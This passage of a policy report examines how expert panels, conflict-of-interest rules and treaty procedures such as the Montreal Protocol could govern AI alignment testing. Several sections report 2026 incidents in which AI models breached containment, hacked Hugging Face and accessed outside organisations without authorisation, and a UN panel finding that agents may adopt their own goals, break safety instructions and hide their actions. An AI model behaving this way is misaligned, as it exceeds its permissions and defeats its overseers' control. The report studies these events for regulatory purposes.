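| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
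| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and 17 people are too few for small differences to matter. Still, a rule that keeps company employees off an advisory panel does little about agenda-setting, the channel the experts named most often. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger transparency and ethics requirements, more access for civil society, and procedural safeguards.

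Companies might gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) later looked for it in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. They discarded very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which reduced the sample from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against documents they had annotated by hand.

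Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

The finding is reassuring about the public part of rule-making. But a developer's most useful evidence, such as the error rates of its own alignment tests, is unpublished, and a count of citations can't show what a company left out. A cited comment may also have had no effect, even if the agency discusses it at length. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials also meet companies in private, so a regulator who wants to limit influence over its alignment tests should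 publish a record of its meetings and the documents it received, as well as the formal comments.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

Under Article 68 of the AI Act, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, the panel warns the AI Office of systemic risks and advises it on which models belong in the most heavily regulated class. The panel also helps develop methods for evaluating models, including alignment tests.

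*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel, which may have up to 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. No country in that group may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if a qualified person applies. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre together provide the secretariat.

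During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The ban covers only the term itself, so an expert could work for a developer the month before joining the panel or the month after leaving it.

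The Commission pays members only when it appoints them to carry out a task that the AI Office has requested. If they prepare a warning on their own initiative, they can claim only expenses. The AI Office therefore has some influence over which questions get the most attention, though it is not allowed to tell the experts what to conclude.

Recruiting the scientific panel took almost a year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. By then, the duties on general-purpose models had applied for ten months, and the AI Office was two months from gaining its enforcement powers.

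The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members, most of whom are academics. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Eleven come from outside the EU and its three partner countries, one short of the maximum. Among them are Yoshua Bengio and two former OpenAI researchers, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. While the Commission was recruiting, Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argued against national quotas and for appointing people outside the leading companies who had tested advanced models. The Commission kept the quotas but appointed several such people, including Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research.

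A separate Advisory Forum represents companies, civil society and academia. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's members elected two chairs in November, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. This division is sensible because it gives companies a recognised place to argue their case without letting them act as neutral experts.

The panel can do three main things without a request from the AI Office. The numbers in the table are for a panel with all 60 seats filled.

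| Action | Support needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a public-record hearing with companies or others | 3 members | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Request documents from a developer | 20 members | The AI Office can refuse, but must give reasons |
| Issue a formal alert about a model | 31 members | The AI Office takes action or closes the alert |

Members can issue an alert under Article 90 if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the most heavily regulated class. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can then demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also designate the model as belonging to the most heavily regulated class.

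### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel's first big subject was two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, says that the AI Office sent formal requests for information because it judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents.

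On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, on how easily people can monitor models, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, took part. Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to answer three:

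- In which instances, including any not yet public, had their models breached containment?
- Had any of these affected the EU?
- What had the companies since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices?

The Commission has not identified which questions came from the panel. The question about all breaches is the most useful, because a company can choose which incidents to publicise. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, so the panel's advice may soon affect what counts as adequate monitoring.

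On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations, which can end in fines, could open the same month.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The panel could help, because the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model directly.

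The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Its initial work will cover five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and wider social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Alignment tests could come under either evaluations or loss of control, so somebody should decide early which group is responsible for them. The Commission gave no dates for results.

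### What the panel cannot do

The panel cannot amend Article 55, move the compute threshold or revise the Code of Practice, and it can demand documents only through the AI Office. Even if all 60 members agreed that models had learned to recognise a particular alignment test, the test would stay acceptable until the Commission decided otherwise.

The alert procedure would not help much either, because an alert must concern a model, not a method. The members could still write an opinion on the test, and the secretariat would normally have to publish it, but nobody would have to answer it. The AI Office must give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, even though an alert is the more serious step and needs more votes.

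### The American air committee

American law gives a stronger position to the outside specialists who check the EPA's reviews of air quality standards. They form the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1977. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and somebody from a state pollution agency. The committee also recommends whether to change the standards. If the EPA proposes a rule that differs from that advice in an important respect, it must explain why.

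In 2006 the committee recommended a yearly limit for fine particles of 13 or 14 micrograms per cubic metre, but the EPA kept it at 15. Because the EPA had to explain its decision, a federal appeals court could examine its reasoning, and in 2009 the court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained how 15 protected the public. The EPA cut the limit to 12 in 2012.

The duty has limits. In 2008 the EPA set the ozone standard at 75 parts per billion, although the committee had recommended between 60 and 70. The same court upheld the health-based standard in 2013, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its advice rested on science alone or also on a judgment about how much risk to accept. An AI panel should therefore separate its scientific findings from its judgments about acceptable risk. For example, it could report as a finding that a test missed 14 of 20 planted failures,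 and state separately its judgment that this is too many, which the regulator has more freedom to disagree with.

An agency can also avoid explaining itself by not deciding. In June 2023 the committee advised cutting the ozone limit from 70 parts per billion to between 55 and 60. Two months later the EPA began a new review instead of proposing a limit. A drafter could close this gap by having the duty to respond begin on the date of the advice.

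Choosing members has caused more trouble than the duty to explain. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone receiving an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees, arguing that grant recipients could not be independent of it. Scientists who worked for regulated companies or took money from them could still serve. Because the EPA is a major funder of pollution research, the rule excluded many of the people who knew most about pollution.

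In February 2020 a federal court in New York ruled against the EPA's ban on grant holders serving as advisers because the agency had not justified it. In April an appeals court in Washington also found the ban unlawful. The agency had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that grant holders could give impartial advice, or considered that the ban might exclude the best-qualified candidates. The EPA dropped the ban that summer, after it had been in force for more than two years.

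Later administrations replaced the members. In March 2021 the EPA under President Biden dismissed the whole committee, arguing that the previous administration had compromised the selection of members. In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the agency dismissed all the members again. The law requires the EPA to have a committee and respond to its advice, but it does little to stop the head of the agency from choosing new members who will give advice the agency prefers.

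The EU regulation better protects advisers who give unwelcome advice. It lets the Commission remove members who resign or stop meeting its independence or confidentiality requirements, but it does not list unwelcome advice as a ground for dismissal. The Commission could still decline to renew a member after two years.

### Bodies that only assess evidence

Some expert groups do not advise a particular regulator. For the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, about 100 experts summarise research on AI risks and ways to reduce them. The report does not recommend particular policies.

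The UN General Assembly set up another such body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The panel announced its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's 40 members concluded that the incident combined three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The members were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

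When no rule depends directly on expert advisers' findings, companies and governments have less reason to fight over each sentence. But a regulator can also ignore those findings. A law could require the regulator to publish a response whenever the advisers find that a testing method has become unreliable. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, builds expert assessments into its timetable for decisions.

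Even bodies without regulatory power can have conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts after the investigation. The EU's ban on contracts with providers would not cover a grant from a foundation that had invested in a provider, although an expert might have to declare the grant.

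The groups also share members. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. He may well be the best-qualified person for each role, but a regulator shouldn't count agreement among these bodies as four independent opinions.

### Safeguards and their costs

Conflict-of-interest rules are the most obvious safeguard. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission from an Irish civil liberties group, argued that regulators must eliminate conflicts of interest because managing them doesn't work. It noted that AI companies had invested heavily in universities and think tanks, and cited a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine because of a conflict of interest among the experts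 consulted. A developer could challenge an alignment test on the same ground, so lax rules could weaken the regulator as well as the advice it receives.

A strict conflict-of-interest rule excludes people with useful experience, as the EPA's ban on grant holders did. It can also make it harder for a panel to act. An EU alert needs a majority of the panel's members, not just of those who vote. If 12 of the 60 stood aside because of conflicts, the alert would still need 31 votes, or 65% of the remaining 48. A better rule would lower the threshold when members stand aside.

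The AI Office is considering a scoring system for the outside evaluators who test models for developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Scores allow finer distinctions than a ban on evaluators with ties to the provider, but strong qualifications could make up for weak independence unless the regulator sets a minimum score for each.

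Fixed terms protect advisers from dismissal, but renewable ones give them a reason to please whoever renews them. A single four-year term would remove that incentive, but advisers would leave just as they had learned the job. Because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* objected to filling vacancies from a reserve list and preferred a new call for applicants. All 60 current terms end around June 2028, two months before the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Replacing half of the panel each year would avoid a complete change of advisers just before that report.

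Advisers also need to see the evidence. Developers reasonably worry that documents or access to a model could leak, so the EU shows requested documents only to the member leading the task and those contributing to it, usually three people. The other 57 members would have to rely on those three when deciding whether to support an alert. Letting any voting member read the documents in a secure room would increase the risk of leaks but allow a better-informed vote.

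Publishing the panel's advice lets outsiders check it and makes it harder for a regulator to misrepresent it. However, a detailed account of an alignment test could help a developer train its models to pass. Advisers may also write more cautiously if they expect companies to quote them in court. The panel could publish its conclusions, votes and dissents immediately, and keep test questions secret until the regulator retires them. The EU allows exceptions to publication for trade secrets, but also for the "strategic interests of the Union", which is vague enough to cover a finding that embarrasses a European developer.

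A duty to follow the advice or explain why not, like the EPA's, is the strongest of these safeguards. Its critics worry that unelected experts will end up making the rules, because regulators will find it easier to follow the advice than to defend rejecting it in court. That is a good reason not to make the advice binding, but having to explain a disagreement seems a modest burden. If the AI Office had to respond within 30 days, a finding that a test had failed could not go unanswered for years.

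Independent funding would let advisers investigate problems that the regulator would prefer to leave alone, but money without conditions is hard to find. Governments can cut budgets, donors have their own interests, and industry fees can give companies influence. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that now cover well over half the cost of reviewing medicines, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. A levy on AI developers would be safer if the law fixed the amount and a research council distributed it.

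Rival experts can expose a badly chosen advisory panel. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a group of about 20 specialists who were helping its air-quality advisory committee review particle pollution. The group met without the agency in 2019 and recommended a yearly limit between 8 and 10 micrograms per cubic metre. The official committee mostly favoured keeping the limit at 12, and the EPA kept it there in 2020, but under the next administration the agency lowered it to 9.

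Companies can use expert committees to create doubt. In 1954, American cigarette makers founded a research committee that helped them present the link between smoking and cancer as unsettled for decades. Alignment testing can partly avoid this problem, because a regulator can give company-funded and independent experts the same models with planted failures and compare how many each group finds. Companies can still pay for larger audit teams, but the regulator knows which failures were planted and can see which ones each team missed.

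### Advisers with interests of their own

Advisers who are independent of developers can still give poor advice. Carpenter and Moss focus on industry but note that activists or unions can also divert regulation from the public interest if they value something, such as safety, more than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument against a central AI regulator, which is that lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other established groups might all try to influence the regulator because AI threatens their income.

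The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes how safety campaigners and companies can unintentionally help each other. Campaigners persuade legislators to concentrate on possible harms and controls. Industry lobbyists then shape the controls so that large companies can afford them and small rivals cannot. An expensive alignment test could favour large companies in this way even if the experts who proposed it had no link to any company.

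Experts may also overstate a risk because of how people judge them. An adviser will face public blame for clearing a model that later causes a disaster, but few outsiders will notice the money developers lose if the adviser demands an unnecessary test. A scientist who has spent years developing an alignment test also has a reason to want the law to require it. The EU panel includes people who drafted the code and people whose organisations test models. They should not help judge their own methods, though they can explain them to the members who do.

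A regulator can check for overstatement by asking advisers for predictions that it can later compare with results. Suppose two advisers estimate the probability that each of ten alignment tests will fail its next trial, and three tests do fail. One adviser had said 90% for every test and the other 30%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better:

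$$\text{Adviser who said 90\%:}\quad \frac{3 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 7 \times (0.9-0)^2}{10} = 0.57$$

$$\text{Adviser who said 30\%:}\quad \frac{3 \times (0.3-1)^2 + 7 \times (0.3-0)^2}{10} = 0.21$$

The same calculation would expose an adviser who plays down risks, such as one who had given a 1% probability for every test. But it works only for questions that a trial can settle within a few months. Nobody can score a 20-year forecast of catastrophe from misaligned AI in time to choose next year's advisers.

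## Adjusting obligations as the Montreal Protocol does

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten the limits on a chemical after experts report on it. The new limits bind every member country, even those that voted against them, and no parliament has to ratify them. The treaty covers chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In the stratosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified the treaty, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2018).

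### Adjustments and amendments

A change to an existing limit is called an adjustment. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the procedure in Articles 2(9) and 6:

1. At least every four years, governments assess the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels must report within a year.
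2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. Governments try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment binds all parties six months after the UN notifies them, unless the decision sets a different date.

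Governments adjusted the treaty at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, each time by consensus, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The voting rule still matters, because a country that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise. The original rule required support from countries that consumed at least half of the chemicals, which favoured industrialised countries. According to UNEP, an amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced it with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. About 150 of the 198 parties count as developing countries, so 24 of the other 48 could block an adjustment. A country that cannot accept an adjustment may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but none has left.

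An adjustment can change a single number. In 1995 governments lowered a cap on one group of chemicals by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight", according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. At the same meeting they cut the factor that converts tonnes of the pesticide methyl bromide into ozone damage from 0.7 to 0.6.

Adding a new chemical takes an amendment. Governments can adopt one by a two-thirds majority, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, according to UNEP's *Article 9*. The table compares amendments with adjustments. The dates for adjustments come from *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) and UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*.

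| Change | Route | Adopted | In force | Months | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster cuts in CFCs | Adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | All parties |
| Limits on more chemicals, including two solvents | Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 | Countries that ratify |
| Lower cap on HCFCs, a CFC substitute | Adjustment | December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 | All parties |
| Limits on HFCs, a later substitute | Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 | Countries that ratify |
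| Extra permitted uses of HCFCs | Adjustment | November 2018 | June 2019 | 7 | All parties |

The first two rows come from the same meeting. Individual countries can take much longer to ratify an amendment than the table suggests. The United States government pushed for the 2016 amendment, but the country did not ratify it until October 2022. In 1990 governments recommended reviewing the amendment procedure to speed it up (UNEP, *Decision II/16*), but countries still have to ratify amendments.

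The Montreal Protocol discourages countries from staying out of its amendments by restricting their trade. Under Article 4, a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, and members must ban imports of it from non-members and exports of it to them. A country that has not ratified an amendment can get an exception if it complies with the limits and submits data to show this.

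An adjustment also has to bind the companies that make the chemicals, which usually takes a change in national law. The US Clean Air Act has provided for this since 1990 by requiring the EPA to speed up its own phase-out whenever governments speed up the one in the treaty. An AI statute could likewise require a regulator to apply a tighter international limit without waiting for the legislature.

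### The CFC schedule

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to freeze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from July 1993 and 50% below it from July 1998. According to the original text published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the last cut would take effect without a further vote unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

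Governments then replaced this schedule twice in five years. The table shows industrialised countries' consumption limits in a given year, as a percentage of the 1986 level. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

| Schedule agreed in | 1994 | 1996 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 1990 | 100 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 1992 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From 1994 to 2000, the 1987 schedule would have let these countries consume nearly five times as much as they did in 1986. The 1990 schedule dropped the 20% cut but made the remaining cuts earlier and deeper, which reduced the figure to about two and a half times the 1986 amount. The 1992 schedule reduced it to half the 1986 amount, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

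When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, it had no assessment panels, and nobody had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole that British scientists had reported over Antarctica two years earlier. Aircraft measurements largely settled that question within weeks. CFCs had few substitutes because chemical companies had mostly stopped developing them around 1980, when they no longer expected strict regulation.

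In 1989, the first science panel concluded that atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century even if every country met the 1987 limits. The technology panel judged that countries could cut the five CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Makers of food packaging had already switched to HCFC-22, which does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone, and some electronics companies had begun cleaning circuit boards with a solvent derived from orange peel. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out the five CFCs by 2000.

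In late 1991 the scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the populated middle latitudes in spring and summer as well as in winter. The technology panel thought that industrialised countries could stop using nearly all CFCs between 1995 and 1997. Companies had started to produce HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, and carmakers were preparing to use it in air conditioning. Governments brought the phase-out forward to 1996.

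HCFCs allowed more time for this transition but also harm ozone, so governments added limits on them by amendment in 1992. In 2006 the scientific panel estimated that ozone over the middle latitudes would recover around 2049, about five years later than its 2002 estimate, partly because companies were making more HCFC-22 than expected. By then hydrocarbons and HFCs had replaced HCFCs in many products. In 2007 governments brought forward the developing countries' freeze on HCFCs from 2016 to 2013 and their phase-out from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. They also raised the cut in consumption required of industrialised countries by 2010 from 65% to 75%.

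HFCs do not deplete ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and limiting them required the 2016 amendment. Companies had twice switched from a chemical the treaty restricted to one it did not yet restrict. AI developers could respond similarly to a limit on training compute, for example by improving old models with training that uses less compute and doesn't count toward the limit. A treaty that could adjust only the size of the limit would then need an amendment to cover that training.

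Adjustments can also loosen a rule. The 2018 adjustment allowed small amounts of HCFCs for servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. This would not have been possible if adjustments could only tighten rules.

### Companies on the technical panels

The EU bars members of its AI panel from having contracts with AI providers. A similar rule would have excluded many of the people who advised governments on CFCs. Engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals sat on the technology panel and its committees, often while their employers paid for their time. They served as individuals and had to agree on a text with experts from governments and universities. Since the 1990s, a code of conduct has required members to disclose their interests.

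Many of the panel's members worked for companies that bought CFCs. A telephone manufacturer needed clean circuit boards but did not care whether it used CFCs to clean them, and its engineers could recognize a false claim that nothing else would work. By early 1992 the Canadian company Northern Telecom had stopped using CFC solvents and reported that the change saved money, which made it hard for competitors to keep telling the panel that stopping was impossible.

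Producers had more to lose, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed strict limits for years, arguing that the science was too uncertain. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit on production, but in early March 1988 its chairman still told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

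DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if the evidence became convincing, and the timing suggests that the report mattered. But the company also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the substitutes sold for several times the price and were difficult for smaller companies to make. A ban would create a market for products that DuPont was well placed to sell.

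An AI developer with a good alignment test has less reason than DuPont had to want a legal requirement, because a required test mainly creates work for the developer. A regulator could reduce this difference by letting the developer charge rivals a regulated fee for the test. Outside groups would still have to check that the test worked, since the developer would profit from exaggerating its performance.

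Methyl bromide is the treaty's best-known example of influence in the other direction. Farmers inject it into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Industrialised countries agreed to end its use by 2005, except for "critical uses" that governments would approve together. A use qualified if losing it would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. Governments applied on behalf of their growers, and a committee under the technology panel recommended how much to allow. Governments could not agree on the first exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held an extraordinary one in March 2004.

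The United States received by far the largest exemptions:

| Year | Approved for the United States (tonnes) | Share of its 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2014 | 442 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

It stopped applying for exemptions after 2016. The treaty has never limited the use of methyl bromide to fumigate cargo against pests, and this use still consumes about 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide.

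The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for allowing more than the international decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that those decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. The court reasoned that treating them as law would raise doubts about whether Congress may delegate lawmaking to an international body. A drafter who wants an international limit to bind companies in the United States should therefore write that requirement into the statute.

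Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture doesn't fit the CFC panels, since advice from company engineers helped governments set earlier phase-out dates. It comes closer to fitting the methyl bromide exemptions. Governments had agreed to cut use to zero, but growers and fumigant companies lobbied for exemptions, and American farmers got over a third of the old amount in the first year. Some of those farmers lacked an equally effective alternative, though, and the exemptions shrank every year, so this looks like weak capture at most. The parties limited the damage by approving exemptions for fixed periods and in publicly listed tonnages. An exemption from a required alignment test should also expire after a fixed period unless the developer shows again that it needs one.

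### Six premises of the comparison with AI

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure works partly because governments can measure what the treaty limits. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, and each chemical is weighted by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and the fire-fighting gas halon 1301 a weight of 10, so a country can add up the weighted amounts and compare the total with its limit. Regulators can also measure training compute, to within about a factor of two. But no stable factor converts compute into danger, because algorithms improve each year and get more out of the same compute. Alignment has no unit of measurement. The nearest equivalent is the share of deliberately planted failures that a test detects, which depends on how hard the failures are to find.

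Governments could therefore use the Montreal procedure for a compute threshold now, though its timetable is slow for AI. A proposal must circulate for six months, and adjustments have taken about eight months after adoption to become binding. Over those 14 months, the largest training runs would grow about fivefold if their compute kept growing fourfold a year. The protocol allows up to four years between assessments, and in that time the runs would grow 256-fold. An AI treaty would need yearly assessments and a much shorter notice period, or a schedule of future thresholds that governments agree on in advance.

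A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and only a few developers build the most advanced AI models. This makes inspection easier but gives a few governments much power. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after 11 ratifications from countries responsible for at least two-thirds of consumption, so its members would not be bound while the main users stayed out. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. On those figures, a treaty with a two-thirds threshold could not take effect without the United States.

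The voting rule would raise the same problem. Suppose an AI treaty required, to adjust its obligations, a majority of the countries that host leading developers and a majority of all the others. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto, because one vote out of two is not a majority. If a third host joined, any two could outvote the other, but a country that expected to be outvoted might not sign.

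The Montreal Protocol's technology panel could name a chemical or process to replace CFCs and estimate when it would be on sale. There is no comparable substitute for a powerful model whose alignment nobody can verify. The closest would be an equally capable model that is easier to monitor, but models are currently becoming harder to monitor. However, governments agreed on the first CFC cuts before most substitutes existed, and the cuts gave companies a reason to develop them. A schedule for alignment could work similarly if governments agreed on what to measure.

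Trade measures helped bring countries into the ozone treaty. Members banned CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. As the treaty required, members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. AI services are more like those circuit boards than like CFCs, because a customer cannot tell from a model's answer whether the developer ran the required tests. The most advanced chips would be easier to control than answers, since very few companies can make them.

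Developing countries joined partly because they would receive financial help. Article 5 says that their ability to comply "will depend upon" money and technology from richer countries, and a country can report that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. Until members have discussed the case, they cannot use the non-compliance procedure against that country. The Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, has since paid out billions of dollars, for instance to convert refrigerator factories. Few poorer countries have advanced AI developers that would need such help, so they would be more likely to want access to models, computing power and people who can test the models. Providing this would probably cost less, but these countries would also have less bargaining power than China and India had in 1990, when both could have kept expanding their use of CFCs outside the treaty.

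The last premise is that governments agree on the harm. They didn't need proof in 1987, but they shared a plausible theory, a measured hole in the ozone layer and an idea of which chemicals to limit. In September 2026, when leaders at the UN General Assembly called for stronger AI oversight, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). That summer's incidents have reduced disagreement about whether AI agents can act against instructions, but governments still disagree about how serious this could become.

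### Tacit acceptance in shipping treaties

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, used a different process for its 1960 convention on the safety of ships. An amendment took effect only after two-thirds of member governments had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few countries completed the acceptance process.

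The 1974 version of the convention changed the default for amendments to technical rules from rejection to acceptance. Governments adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority and set a period for objections, normally two years and at least one. The amendment then counts as accepted unless objections come from more than a third of members, or from members that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure, which lawyers call tacit acceptance, to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002. The code took effect in July 2004.

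A government that objects to an amendment to a maritime treaty is not bound by it, whereas a country outvoted on a Montreal adjustment must comply or leave the treaty. The right to opt out makes a treaty easier to join, but it could be a serious weakness in an AI treaty, because the country that objects might be the one that hosts a leading developer. If objections were weighted by computing capacity, as maritime treaties weight them by tonnage, the United States could block every amendment alone.

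The opt-out does less harm in shipping because port inspectors can hold a visiting ship to the rules their own country has accepted, even if the ship's home country has not. The EU similarly regulates every AI developer that sells there, wherever it is based. Several large markets that accepted the same testing rule could therefore apply it to a developer whose own government had objected, at least for the models it sold to them. They could not apply it to models that a company uses only internally in its home country.

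Tacit acceptance would suit the technical details of alignment testing better than the general duty to assess misalignment. A testing annex could specify how many planted failures a trial needs or which tests regulators have suspended, and changes to it would take effect unless enough governments objected within a set period, such as three months. The general duty would stay in the main treaty, which governments would have to ratify.

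### Current proposals for international bodies

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), initially signed by twenty governments and the president of the European Commission. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States and China were not part of the initiative (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

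Crossing the capability threshold would trigger a meeting, which could make international responses much faster than a four-year assessment cycle. But the call doesn't specify what would happen if the governments met and disagreed, or whether the institution's standards would bind anyone. It has a version of the Montreal Protocol's Article 6 but not yet of Article 2(9). A UN summit in Barbados on 23 November took up the call, according to a Finnish minister quoted in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

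Canada proposes a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts by September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December he said something had to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises asks them to back the board.

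The new board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board coordinates financial regulators and publishes recommendations, and its members review one another's progress, but the recommendations are not legally binding. If the new board worked the same way, it could revise its advice on alignment tests as often as it liked, with no treaty to ratify. This would suit methods that are still changing quickly, and it could help regulators compare results. But national regulators would have to put the advice into their own rules, and a government that disliked it could ignore it.

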